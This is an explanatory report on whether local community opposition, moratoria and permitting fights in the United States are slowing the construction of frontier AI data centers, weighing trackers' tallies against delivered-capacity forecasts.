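# Can Community Opposition Slow the Growth of Frontier AI Compute?

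## How a frontier data center is built, and who can refuse it

Frontier AI compute consists of the chips that companies use to train and run the most capable AI models, and the data centers that house and power those chips. Most of it is in the United States, where residents and local governments have begun to reject, pause and delay new data centers. If enough sites fail, AI developers will have less computing power than they planned for, and AI progress could slow. But the refusals may stop only projects that nobody was going to build, or developers may move the others to another county, federal land, a site with its own power plant or another country. To tell these cases apart, readers need to know something about what a data center consists of and how many separate permissions it needs.

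### Why the unit is the gigawatt

An AI data center, as Epoch AI defines it, is one or more buildings near each other that share an owner or operator and run hardware specialised for AI. Epoch AI is a research organisation that estimates the size of these data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. The computers are kept in cabinets called racks. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard rack from the chip company Nvidia, which is a little over two metres tall and holds 72 GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Air alone cannot remove that much heat, so operators pipe liquid past the chips and release the heat through rows of large chillers or cooling towers outside.

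Electricity largely determines where a company can build a frontier data center. Google and Amazon use their own chips while Meta and Microsoft mostly buy Nvidia's, so analysts measure the size of data centers by their power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), a 1 GW site uses as much electricity as around a million American homes.

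A data center's power capacity can be measured in two ways. IT power is the capacity available to chips, servers and other computing equipment. Total facility power also includes cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes by default that total facility power is 1.2 times IT power for hyperscalers (the few companies, such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, that build and run very large data centers) and 1.4 times for everyone else. It estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion, including $26 billion for servers and networking. Companies often announce total facility power, and often for the finished campus, so a "gigawatt campus" may have far less than a gigawatt of working computers.

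The largest AI data center Epoch AI knew of in late November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with 1,246 MW of IT power. It belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, which serves the AI developer Anthropic, was second with 1,037 MW, and the Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, which Oracle runs for OpenAI, had 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

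In August 2024 the record for power capacity at a single site was 237 MW, at a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska. Epoch AI fitted a trend to the six records between then and June 2026 and found that the record grew 2.3 times a year, doubling about every 10 months (90% confidence interval: 8 to 13 months). Computing capacity has grown faster. Epoch measures it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's peak performance. In June 2026 it estimated that this record was growing 3.3 times a year, doubling every seven months. Most of the gap is explained by newer chips, which do more work per watt. Epoch estimates that a megawatt supported about 340 H100-equivalents at Papillion in 2024 and supports nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2 now. This matters for efforts to limit compute through land and power, because a county can refuse a new building but ordinarily has no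 vote when an operator puts better chips into an existing one.

Both trends rest on a handful of data points, and Epoch expects each power estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only 80% of the time. The projections are less certain. Three sites that Epoch expects to set power records in 2028 would each have about half the power that the trend predicts, but Epoch considers this weak evidence of a slowdown. It also says the dates could slip if the sites run into technical problems or political resistance.

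Epoch's database, the best public count, covers 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW with cooling and other overhead. Epoch estimates that these sites hold about 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. Much of the rest is probably in smaller data centers that are harder to find.

### From a land option to first power

Published build times differ a great deal, mainly because they start from different moments. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) say in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that a project can take more than four years from when the land is bought. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of data center capacity. Epoch starts counting when satellite images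 or permits show land clearing or construction, and by then a developer has usually spent a long time acquiring land, power and permits. Most of the chances to refuse a project fall in that earlier period.

The developer first secures land by buying it, leasing it long-term, or signing an option or exclusivity agreement that holds the site while the developer investigates it. Big operators do this in several places at once. Public bodies have little say at this stage unless one of them owns part of the land.

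The developer then needs permission from a city council, county board or zoning board to put a data center there. The National Association of Counties (NACo)'s *Informational Primer and County Considerations* (2026) lists the usual tools: zoning ordinances, conditional or special use permits with site-specific requirements, site plan review, and development agreements. How much power these give a board depends on the local code. Some codes allow data centers "by right" in certain zones, which means that a project meeting the zoning criteria is approved automatically and the local government cannot attach conditions, according to AI Now Institute's *Establish Conditional Use Permits*, which argues for stricter rules. Elsewhere the board judges each project. National League of Cities' *Data Centers Fact Sheet* (2025) gives a Virginia example of each approach: Fairfax County allows data centers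 by right in selected industrial and commercial zones, with buffers and size thresholds, while Harrisonburg has abolished by-right approval and requires a special use permit even in industrial zones. Where the zone does not allow data centers at all, the developer must ask for a rezoning, which usually requires a public vote by elected officials. A moratorium, a temporary legal halt to new applications, permits or construction, also takes effect at this stage.

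Residents object to where data centers are built, how they are powered, how they affect the community and the environment, and what costs may reach consumers, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Key Considerations for Data Center Development* (2026). The Center, which consulted more than 150 people across the country, warns that the industry could lose public consent for future projects if it does not address these concerns.

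Developers usually seek a power supply while they seek zoning approval. Connecting to the grid, called interconnection, begins with a study of the load, followed by a formal application, a study of how the load would affect the wider system, a service contract with the utility and, often, new substations or transmission lines. *Data Center Zoning & Land Use Considerations*, from the building contractors' trade association AGC, puts utility coordination and construction at 24 to more than 60 months. Knuhtsen and colleagues report waits of 7 to 10 years in several metropolitan areas.

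Several bodies can delay a project at this stage. The utility may lack capacity, and the grid operator (ERCOT in most of Texas) may find that the system cannot carry the load. Texas now makes applicants prove they control their site, pay at least $100,000 for a study and accept mandatory cuts in supply under certain conditions. A utility may also need approval from the state utility commission, which regulates what it charges, for a special contract with a large customer or for a new power plant to serve that customer. Residents who have lost a zoning vote can often take part in the commission's proceedings, where the debate shifts to electricity bills.

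A developer who does not want to wait for the grid can generate electricity at or beside the data center, which the industry calls behind-the-meter power. This avoids the interconnection queue but requires more approvals from other agencies. Almost every data center already needs an air quality permit for its diesel backup generators, and gas turbines need one too. Under one part of the federal Clean Air Act, facilities that emit more than 100 tons of pollutants a year face major permitting requirements, and diesel generators on a gigawatt scale could reach that threshold within a few hours. Gas burns more cleanly, but the site needs a supply of it, and an interstate pipeline needs approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

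Project Jupiter is a campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, that STACK Infrastructure is developing for Oracle and OpenAI. The project dealt with most of these agencies within a few months. Knuhtsen and colleagues reconstruct the case from public filings. The plan included two gas-fired plants on the site, and the applicant filed each as a minor source of pollution, with nitrogen oxide emissions just under the major-source threshold of 250 tons a year. The New Mexico Environment Department, the state's air regulator, calculated that one plant could emit up to 521 tons a year and the other up to 388. In March 2026 the department postponed its decisions by three months and ordered a public hearing, citing about 7,155 comments and the applicant's intention to amend the filings.

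Oracle then gave up the turbines for fuel cells, which would emit far less but still run on gas, and the gas needed a new pipeline. The State Land Office had already denied the pipeline a route across state land. FERC's staff protested that the state's historic preservation office had not signed off, and in May FERC opened a full review that required a study of alternative routes. Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their forecast of first power to 2029, although Oracle told investors in June to expect delivery in the first half of 2027. In November Epoch still projected that the campus would reach 1,750 MW in 2028.

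It is hard to say how much of this delay the opponents caused. Knuhtsen and colleagues attribute it to a permit strategy that left too little margin below the legal limit, the need for a pipeline, and organised local opposition that slowed every step. The developer would have needed the pipeline even without opponents.

Once construction starts, outsiders have fewer chances to stop a project, though local building and water permits may still be outstanding. In Epoch AI's 2025 figures, reaching 1 GW of total facility power takes 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction. The one-year figure was the owner's projection for Colossus 2, and it was optimistic. Epoch's later data show the site with only 239 MW of IT power in January 2026 and 946 MW in June. Campuses open one building at a time. For each building, Epoch assumes about 150 days between the finished roof and first operation, to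 fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network.

Projects can fall behind at this stage for reasons unrelated to local opposition. At a New Jersey site for the cloud company Nebius, the developer DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 MW in four months. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that it took ten or eleven, because suppliers were late and installing the cooling and electrical equipment took much longer than putting up the building shell.

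### What counts as slowing

Announced capacity and delivered capacity differ so much because a data center takes a long time to get from land to operation. Announced capacity is what a developer has said it will build, and it may lack permits, power, financing or a customer. Delivered capacity has buildings and power and is ready for chips. In February 2025, Cloudburst announced a 1.2 GW data center in San Marcos, Texas. The company planned to have only 50 MW running in 2026, but some public estimates counted the full 1.2 GW for that year. Analysts differ on when to count a project as real. Knuhtsen and colleagues start to take a project seriously when it has at least two, and preferably all three, of land, a defined source of power and approved permits. Epoch adds a planned site to its database only after construction has started.

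Suppose a county board rejects a 500 MW data center due to open in January 2028. People who say the county slowed AI down could mean four different things.

If the developer gives up, the project is cancelled and counts of blocked capacity rise by 500 MW. AI developers lose that 500 MW only if the data center would otherwise have opened and its customer cannot find the same capacity elsewhere. Cancelling a project that had no grid connection and no customer does not reduce the capacity available to them.

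The board may instead change its mind after a year of hearings. Total capacity would then be up to 500 MW lower during 2028 and catch up afterwards. Delaying one site has little effect on the total if the others open on time. But the industry is growing so fast that if every large site slipped by ten months, the largest site on any given date would have half the capacity the trend predicts.

The developer may also build in the next county. This is displacement, in which blocked capacity is built in another place or form, so the total falls by less than the amount blocked. AI developers lose the time the move takes, plus any capacity lost if the new site is smaller. Developers have good reason to move quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, used a financial model of data center investment to estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100 MW American site more than $500 million over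 its life.

The remaining possibility is that opposition reduces the total capacity delivered by a given date. Only this would show that communities can slow the growth of frontier AI compute. Cancellations, delays and moves are evidence of such a reduction, but sometimes poor evidence. Nobody can observe what would have been built if a county had approved a project it refused, so the case has to rest on forecasts made before the disputes, counts of what developers deliver, and what happened to individual projects after a refusal.

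People who have looked at this hold three main views. Some think local opposition has become a real constraint because it now reaches large, well-financed projects and delays some of them by years. Knuhtsen and colleagues think it has had little effect on delivered capacity because nearly all the projects that fail were speculative and would not have delivered any in 2026 anyway. Others expect most of the blocked capacity to be built later in friendlier counties, behind the meter or abroad.

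## The case that local opposition has become a real constraint

Local refusals now come from nearly every state. One county's refusal changes little, because the developer can usually try another, but Fortune (2026) argues that "a thousand local objections, each individually reasonable" add up to "a national constraint" on what the AI industry can build. In February, Axios' *Local opposition creates roadblocks for AI boom* (2026) described opposition as the one thing that could slow the boom, and added that it "arguably already has". By August, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called the backlash "the new existential threat to AI".

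Part of the argument is that the industry has almost no spare capacity. The property firm JLL put the vacancy rate in American data centers at 1% in 2025, according to Axios. A company that loses a site therefore cannot easily rent equivalent space while it looks for another site.

Opponents also fight projects that have money and customers behind them. In December 2025, residents of Port Washington, Wisconsin, a town of about 12,000 people, started a petition to recall the mayor for supporting a $15 billion data center for OpenAI and Oracle (Commercial Observer, *Opposition to Data Centers Has Scrambled the Calculations Behind the Asset*, 2026). Hyperscalers withdrew plans in several states in 2025 after residents objected, and Latitude Media (2026) calls Google's withdrawal in Indiana the best-known case.

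Local officials have little to gain by resisting voters who oppose data centers. In a June 2026 Echelon Insights poll reported by Axios, only 27% of voters said they would support an AI data center in their community. That was less support than for any other project in the poll, including a nuclear power plant.

Opponents have also become better organised. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites Miquel Vila, who leads research at the tracker Data Center Watch, as saying that developers have moved beyond established markets such as Northern Virginia into rural areas with little experience of large data centers, where hearings are more heated. National organisations including Greenpeace and the NAACP have backed a coalition of 500 groups. In some places, residents organised after hearing rumours of a data center, before anyone had filed a plan. Vila expects more of the fights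 to go to court, with opponents hiring their own lawyers.

Many people in the industry see politics as the greatest constraint on growth, according to Bisnow, a property news outlet. *Aligning Data Center Growth with Community Acceptance in a Constrained Grid* (2026), a commentary in the power trade magazine POWER, calls community acceptance "the toughest bottleneck to break through". People in the industry know their own projects, but they also have a reason to stress local politics, since states and the federal government could override it for them.

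### Data Center Watch's tally

Most of the dollar figures in this debate come from Data Center Watch. This tracker, run by the firm 10a Labs, has followed local disputes nationwide since 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion* (2026). Its researchers add up the announced projects that, in their judgment, local opposition has blocked or delayed.

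The first report put the total at $64 billion as of early 2025, a figure that *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) cites. Data Center Watch (2025) then counted $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025, more than in all earlier quarters since 2023. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reported the highest number of projects so far and described it as "a structural shift rather than a cyclical spike". The next quarter was much lower, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026).

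| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Value | Opposition groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report, to early 2025 | – | $64 billion | – |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | 188 |
| All of 2025 | – | $156 billion | 396 |
| First quarter of 2026 | at least 75 | $130 billion | 833 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | 843 |

The value of disrupted projects fell by almost half just after Data Center Watch had announced a structural shift, and the number of groups, which had doubled in the previous quarter, barely rose. One quarter is weak evidence, because a few very large projects can dominate the total. The second quarter of 2025 alone accounted for $98 billion of that year's $156 billion. Opponents disrupted far more projects in early 2026 than a year before, but the projects were much smaller on average, worth $1.7 billion each in the first quarter of 2026 compared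 with $4.9 billion in the second quarter of 2025.

The fall might even mean that opponents are succeeding. If developers learn which counties are hostile and avoid them, there are fewer fights to count. Data Center Watch's numbers leave out sites that developers never propose, which is probably the best reason to think the numbers are too low.

Data Center Watch's totals may also overstate the loss because they combine blocked and delayed projects, and its public summary for the first quarter of 2026 defines neither term. It sells the project-level data, so outsiders cannot easily check how many of the 75 projects were permanently stopped. A project that lost its permit and one whose hearing was postponed by a few months may both count at full value. News outlets often drop the distinction. A Tom's Hardware headline says opponents blocked 45 projects, but the article says they blocked or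 delayed them.

Heatmap Pro, the data service of the climate news outlet Heatmap, counts cancellations separately. Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash* reports that developers cancelled at least 25 projects in a single year, apparently 2025, and that nearly 100 met some form of opposition, or about one cancellation for every four contested projects. Data Center Watch's rate is much higher. *$98 Billion in Data Centers Blocked in Single Quarter*, a summary of its report for the second quarter of 2025, says that opponents blocked or delayed 66% of the 30 projects that faced organised protest. Much of the gap is probably due to the inclusion of delays, though the two services may also define a contested project differently.

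The dollar figures are also hard to convert into computing power, because announced values differ in what they include. A planned data center in Bessemer, Alabama, would cost $14.5 billion and draw 1,200 MW, according to Commercial Observer, or about $12 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt includes servers and networking. The $130 billion in projects from the first quarter of 2026 would represent about 11 GW at the Bessemer rate, but only about 3.4 GW at Epoch AI's. Developers also have an incentive to announce large investments, because the promise of tax revenue is one of their main arguments at county hearings.

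Tom's Hardware compares the $68 billion for the second quarter of 2026 with the $745 billion that hyperscalers expect to invest during the year. The $745 billion is one year's spending, whereas developers would have spent the $68 billion over several years, and some may never have raised the money. The comparison therefore doesn't show that opponents stopped 9% of the industry's investment.

It can also be hard to establish what caused a project to fail. Data Center Watch's own report lists regulation, the availability of utilities and an aging grid as further reasons why projects stall, according to Rogelberg. She describes a case in Wake County, North Carolina, where Natelli Investments withdrew its applications for a six-building, 250 MW campus. The company blamed changes to the zoning ordinance that had delayed construction, but residents had also petitioned, protested and spoken at public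 meetings about water, air quality and costs. The residents may have stopped the project indirectly by bringing about the zoning changes, or the changes may have been coming anyway. A tally has to attribute all 250 MW to opposition or none of it, even though opposition is only part of the reason many projects fail.

Some of the blocked projects may also come back. Developers have begun to sue over refusals and have won some early victories, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026). Data Center Watch's summaries give new disruptions for each period and do not mention subtracting projects that recover. Anyone who adds up the quarters may count a project twice if a board delays it and then rejects it, and may keep counting it after a judge revives it. SemiAnalysis also objects to another tracker's figures, arguing that large, publicly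 announced projects are the most likely to slip anyway.

### Bernstein's stranded gigawatts

The investment research firm Bernstein measures blocked capacity in gigawatts, which suits the question better. It publishes a monthly count of planned data centers in North America and classifies some of their capacity as "stranded". *US Industrials & Tech* (Dillard, Leslie et al., 2026) put stranded capacity at 32 GW in April 2026, or 11% of a 295 GW project pipeline, and attributed the increase to local opposition. By June it was 38 GW out of 338 GW, according to Live in the Future's *America's Compute NIMBYs Have Frozen 38 GW of Data Center Capacity* (2026). The June figure is second-hand, but it fits the earlier series, which had been growing by about 3 GW a month.

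Live in the Future points out that 38 GW is 2.5 times the 15 GW of data centers operating in the United States, and calls stranded capacity the largest physical constraint on the AI buildout. That would be hard to dispute if opponents had blocked 38 GW that was about to open, but the comparison is between announced capacity and capacity already built, and Bernstein's other numbers make the loss look smaller.

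Stranded capacity rose from 0.9 GW in April 2025 to 21.2 GW in December and 32.4 GW the following April, according to *数据中心项目管道*, a Chinese-language digest of the April report (Dillard, 2026). Over the same twelve months, the pipeline grew from 94 GW to 295 GW, and capacity under construction grew from 21 GW to 59 GW. Stranded capacity grew faster than the pipeline at first, from 1% of it in April 2025 to between 7% and 9% that summer. The jump was so quick that some of it may come from better tracking of failed projects. Since April 2026 the share has stayed at about 11%, so the latest increase in stranded capacity mostly reflects developers proposing more.

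Bernstein's analysts calculate that builders would need ten years to finish everything in the pipeline at the past year's pace of construction. Losing 11% of that pipeline lowers the capacity that opens in 2027 or 2028 only if the lost projects were due to be built early, and many of them probably were not. Independent developers, rather than the hyperscalers, accounted for more than half of April's increase in stranded capacity, and 35% of stranded projects have no disclosed operator. This is weak evidence that the projects were years from opening, since large customers often keep their names out of early filings.

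Live in the Future concedes that the 38 GW total overstates the loss of compute because it includes projects that will relocate to places with less opposition. The site calculated its estimate of $380 billion in frozen investment by multiplying that total by $10 million per megawatt, and the estimate has all the problems of Data Center Watch's dollar figures.

### What the count of moratoria adds

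Moratoria are easier to verify than lost gigawatts, because a local government has to adopt them in public. Michael Bommarito, a legal researcher affiliated with Stanford's CodeX center, reviewed about 4,400 documents and found at least 222 moratoria in 30 states by April 2026. Of the 213 with a recorded date, local governments adopted 59 in 2025 and 130 in the first four months of 2026. Thirty-four communities in Michigan and at least 24 in Georgia had paused data centers.

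The total of 222 includes pauses on solar farms, wind turbines and battery storage, although most are on data centers. Bommarito's *Moratorium Nation* data page (2026) lists 148 as in force, 24 as pending or proposed, and 50 as replaced, expired or rescinded.

Other counts are lower. Tom's Hardware (2026) cites a tracker that listed eight data center moratoria in May 2025 and 69 a year later. The National League of Cities identified 76 local governments that had adopted or attempted a moratorium or ban by August 2026, according to Farmington Voice's *Dozens of U.S. Cities Enact Data Center Moratoriums and Bans* (2026). Only three of the 76 had enacted permanent bans. The League does not claim its list is complete. The counts differ, but both trackers that go back to 2025 show a steep rise since then.

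It is less clear how much capacity the pauses delay. Most last six to twelve months, and some don't stop any projects. Bisnow says Mansfield, Massachusetts, passed its ban although no developer had shown interest. The rules that officials write during a pause may matter more than the pause itself. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that most states now have at least one city or county that has moved to pause construction, and that the resulting variety of local rules adds time and expense to projects. A company that builds in a dozen counties has to learn the rules and lobby the board in each one.

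Many moratoria would also be vulnerable in court. Bommarito read 348 moratorium texts closely and found that 59% do not define the use they restrict. About 77% have no exemptions, even for projects that already have permits, which exposes a county to claims that it has taken property rights without compensation. Fewer than one in four include the detailed findings that judges expect. Several jurisdictions have already rescinded or replaced their moratoria after developers sued, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation* (2026).

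Bommarito finds that Virginia and Pennsylvania prohibit local governments from adopting moratoriums. Virginia has 12% of Bernstein's pipeline, second only to Texas. Virginia's Loudoun County, which Bommarito calls the largest data center market in the world, concluded that it could not lawfully pause applications. It ended by-right approval instead, a change that takes longer than adopting a moratorium and does not halt development.

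### The Prince William Digital Gateway

The industry nevertheless lost one of its largest projects in Virginia. The Prince William Digital Gateway was a plan to build data centers on 2,100 acres, and Live in the Future puts its cost at $100 billion. QTS Realty Trust, one of the developers, took the dispute to court, but by July 2026 it had withdrawn its final appeal and the project was dead.

The case suggests that local opposition can stop established developers as well as amateurs. By Bernstein's figures, QTS has 9% of the planned capacity of firms that rent out data center space, tied with Digital Realty and STACK for the largest share. It gave up even though a company of that size can afford lawyers and can wait, and even though it wanted to build in the state where data centers are most familiar and counties have no power to declare a moratorium.

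It is harder to say how much compute was lost with the Gateway. At $100 billion, the plan is worth more than everything Data Center Watch counted nationwide in the second quarter of 2025, so a quarterly total can depend heavily on a single project. But a campus of that size would probably take a decade or more to complete, so most of its capacity would not have been available in the next few years. The near-term loss is the compute that the first buildings would have provided before QTS or a competitor replaces them.

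### Build times that have not fallen

The most informative evidence for this view is that data center projects are not moving faster, even though companies are spending heavily and have found new ways to get power, such as generating it on site. Helen Kou, who leads research on American power at the energy research firm BloombergNEF, told Latitude Media in early 2026 that her team had expected development times to drop significantly for those reasons. Instead, the team found no change in how long projects take to move from an early stage to a firm commitment, from commitment to construction, or from construction to operation.

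When the team asked why, developers cited local hurdles, such as permitting, and limits on grid connection. Kou concluded that the delays were cancelling out the gains from new technology and new kinds of power deals. For example, a company that saves years by buying its own power plant can lose that time waiting for zoning approval.

This supports a weaker claim than the one in the headlines, because build times had stayed the same rather than getting longer. Kou's explanation comes from conversations with developers, and it combines permitting with interconnection, which is slow even where nobody objects. Capacity can also grow quickly while build times stay constant, if companies start more projects and make them larger, and Kou's team did find a significant increase in total capacity. On this evidence, opponents have helped prevent a speed-up that the industry expected.

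Kou's data also predate most of the opposition. About 60% of the moratoria that Bommarito could date are from the first four months of 2026, as are the 75 projects in Data Center Watch's busiest quarter. A data center that a county refused in the spring of 2026 might not have opened until 2028 or later. People who think opposition is a real constraint can fairly reply that its effect on working data centers has hardly had time to appear, though for the same reason they cannot yet point to the missing capacity.

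## The case that the capacity actually delivered has hardly changed

In June 2026, Knuhtsen and colleagues reported that SemiAnalysis had barely changed its forecasts for the end of 2026 over the previous six months. Its forecast of hyperscalers' capacity at their own North American sites had changed by about 1%, and its forecast for colocation, the data center space that developers build and lease to tenants, had changed by less than 5%. Those six months included the quarter in which Data Center Watch counted at least 75 blocked or delayed projects. If local opposition were already depriving AI developers of much compute, forecasters who track individual building sites should have lowered their forecasts for 2026.

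SemiAnalysis builds this forecast from estimates of when each building will open. Its software searches the websites of thousands of local governments, state agencies and utilities for filings, and its analysts compare these with satellite images, some ordered for a particular site and day. After the 1% revision, the total capacity that AI developers could expect in 2026 was about the same. Individual buildings may still have been late, since an addition at one site can offset a delay at another.

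Knuhtsen and colleagues agree that many projects slip or fail, but argue that some of these never had credible opening dates. The company Energy Abundance announced Data City, a 5 GW campus whose first 300 MW would open in 2026, but satellite images show no sign of construction. In June 2025, APR Energy announced a 400 MW campus in Texas with a first phase due in early 2026, while it was still looking for a customer. A tracker that uses such dates will record the loss of hundreds of megawatts in 2026 that no careful forecaster would have counted on.

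Other projects were real but late. Core Scientific promised the cloud company CoreWeave 250 MW by the end of 2025. In October, satellite images showed that several buildings at Core Scientific's site in Denton, Texas, had no chillers, and SemiAnalysis warned its clients that Core Scientific would miss the date. Core Scientific had at various times blamed delays on permitting, a redesign for new Nvidia hardware, the weather and construction problems. Knuhtsen and colleagues think opponents rarely slow a well-financed project that is already under way. Their main example is Project Jupiter.

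### What makes a project real

The argument depends on separating serious projects from speculative ones. SemiAnalysis counts a project as serious if it has at least two of land, power and permits. Land counts as secured even if the developer has only exclusive rights to it or holds it through a shell company. The power requirement is met once the developer has a grid connection or has procured generation for the site. Permits include construction approvals and, for a site with its own power plant, air permits.

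Knuhtsen and colleagues also look for orders of equipment that takes years to deliver. Several makers of turbines and transformers have sold out their main production lines for three to four years, and buyers pay in advance to hold a place in the queue. A project that fails at a county hearing has usually not ordered any of this equipment. If a project fails after placing an order, the manufacturer gives its place to the next buyer, and the equipment goes to another data center.

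By this standard, most projects that communities have defeated were speculative. Knuhtsen and colleagues mention rejected rezonings in Georgia, withdrawn proposals in more than 20 states, and the decision by Compass, another developer of the Prince William Digital Gateway, to pull out. They say nearly all of these had no equipment on order, no interconnection agreement and no capacity due in 2026.

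The test partly guarantees that result. A project that a county has refused lacks permits by definition, and few developers will order transformers for a site they may not be allowed to use. Even a project with a rich developer and a waiting customer can look speculative until the county board votes. So the finding that opponents mostly stop early projects reflects when counties vote as much as whether the developers were serious.

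Texas offers better evidence of speculation. In April 2026, the grid operator ERCOT was assessing requests from large customers for more than 410 GW, over 87% of it for data centers. Record demand on the Texas grid is about 85 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 GW of the data center requests to be "phantom" demand, which would leave roughly 46 GW that they take seriously. Part of the excess comes from developers who pursue many sites at once to see which gets permits and power first. Speculative filings slowed after Texas began to require proof of site control and a study fee, but requests nationwide still grew from over half a terawatt in December 2025 to over a terawatt in June. A county that removes a few hundred megawatts from such a queue may only be blocking projects that would never have been built.

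SemiAnalysis also checked what the early moratoria covered. Four Indiana counties (Fulton, Marshall, Putnam and White) had paused data centers by April 2026, but none had any data centers, and the firm's model contained only early-stage projects there. Maine, whose governor vetoed a statewide ban, had less than 5 MW planned. These are few examples compared with the 222 moratoria Bommarito had found by then. *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) cites Bommarito's later data, which show 173 new moratoria in June 2026 alone, compared with eight in June 2025.

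Georgia is a harder test because it has both moratoria and a great deal of construction. At least 24 communities there had paused data centers by April. Yet in the first half of 2026, Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia as the market with the most capacity under construction, according to a report by the property firm CBRE, covered in Data Center Frontier's *CBRE*. Atlanta had 2,882 MW under construction, up 52% in a year. Those sites got their approvals earlier, so the pauses may still reduce what opens in 2028, but they had not stopped work already under way.

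CBRE's analysts disagree with SemiAnalysis about opposition. They call it "a serious obstacle" that can increasingly stop projects even after the developer has found power and fiber. They consider winning over the community to now be a constraint "on par with power procurement".

### How "half of 2026 capacity" spread

Knuhtsen and colleagues were responding to a claim that half of the American data center capacity planned for 2026 would be delayed or cancelled. The claim goes back to Sightline Climate, a firm that sells data on energy and infrastructure. *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) described 777 data centers larger than 50 MW, totaling 190 GW, announced since 2024. About 140 of them, totaling at least 16 GW, were due to open in 2026, but only about 5 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW showed no visible progress, although a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build.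 Wang noted that 26% of the capacity expected in 2025 was delayed, and concluded that 30% to 50% of the 2026 capacity could be late too.

Sightline Climate (2026) specified in a press release that these figures were worldwide. They mainly concerned delays, and Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations. Wang told Latitude Media (2026) that delays were worst among smaller and newer companies, which fits SemiAnalysis's account. She attributed the delays to a combination of power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition, and called the opposition "a true material driver of attrition" among planned projects.

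Even Sightline's forecast implied a record year. If 30–50% of the 16 GW was delayed, developers would still open 8 to 11 GW in 2026, compared with nearly 6 GW in 2025, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Wang told Axios that 2026 was on course to beat 2025. Projects were also delayed in 2025, before most of the moratoria, so a good part of the delays Sightline expected for 2026 would probably have occurred without any new opposition.

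Press reports made the claim stronger, and some narrowed it to the United States. Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*, wrote that about a third of the year's planned data centers would be late "or may never be built at all". On April 1, Bloomberg used Sightline's American figures, about 12 GW due in 2026 and 5 GW under construction, in an article about the industry's dependence on Chinese electrical parts. Semafor summarised the article as saying that nearly half of the year's projects were "expected to be delayed or canceled". Tom's Hardware then reported the forecast as something that had already happened, in *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled*, and Slashdot repeated the headline. TechSpot (2026) presented Sightline's worldwide figures of 16 GW and 140 projects as American.

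Some coverage then linked the claim to local politics. Tom's Hardware's *Local political revolts threaten to derail US data center projects* describes residents who blocked data centers and adds that half of all planned American builds "have been delayed". The newsletter Gradient Flow's *12 GW announced. 5 GW under construction. What happens next?* cites the 12 GW and 5 GW figures and argues that opposition has become "a genuine constraint", though it also lists shortages of power, equipment and labour. In late July, Patrizio (2026) still used the cautious version, writing in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* only that the capacity "could be delayed".

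SemiAnalysis objects that Sightline's denominator appears to include mainly large, publicly announced projects. Such a list includes many newcomers' megaprojects and leaves out a lot of ordinary construction. If 6 GW of the 12 GW on the list is late, that is half the list, but it is a much smaller share of the year's capacity if developers are also building many gigawatts that the list omits. Knuhtsen and colleagues say the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction at their own sites. A week later, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, put American additions for 2026 at 21 GW, almost twice Sightline's 12 GW.

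Sightline's figure of 5 GW under construction also appears beside both 16 GW planned worldwide and 12 GW planned in the United States. If both comparisons are right, developers had started on almost none of the 4 GW planned in other countries, which is hard to believe.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) has estimated how much AI data center capacity builders have finished or nearly finished. It followed 93 AI data centers worldwide by satellite and estimated that their capacity grew tenfold in 24 months, to 17 GW in September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The IEA infers potential capacity from images, so the 17 GW may include capacity that does not yet have working chips. Still, growth that large is hard to reconcile with the claim that the industry has lost half its projects.

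### More than 50 gigawatts in 2027

At the end of October 2026, Davis and Olson reported that the industry might add more than 50 GW in 2027 despite over 300 local moratoria. They attributed the forecast to SemiAnalysis, along with estimates that nearly half of that capacity was in advanced construction and that developers had signed $1 trillion in leases. Readers will probably assume the 50 GW figure is for the United States, because it follows a sentence about American data centers in their article.

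The 50 GW is more likely a figure for the world. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) introduce it in *Datacenters 2027* by complaining that people misunderstand the pace of "the global AI datacenter buildout". SemiAnalysis's June forecast for the United States also suggests a global figure. It has annual additions rising from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030, which at a steady growth rate would mean about 30 GW in 2027. The research firm TrendForce expects the world's data centers to need 161 GW in 2026 and over 30% more in 2027, an increase of at least 48 GW, according to Financiarul's *Capacitatea necesară centrelor de date va crește cu 31% în 2026*. The American share of the 50 GW may therefore be closer to 30 GW.

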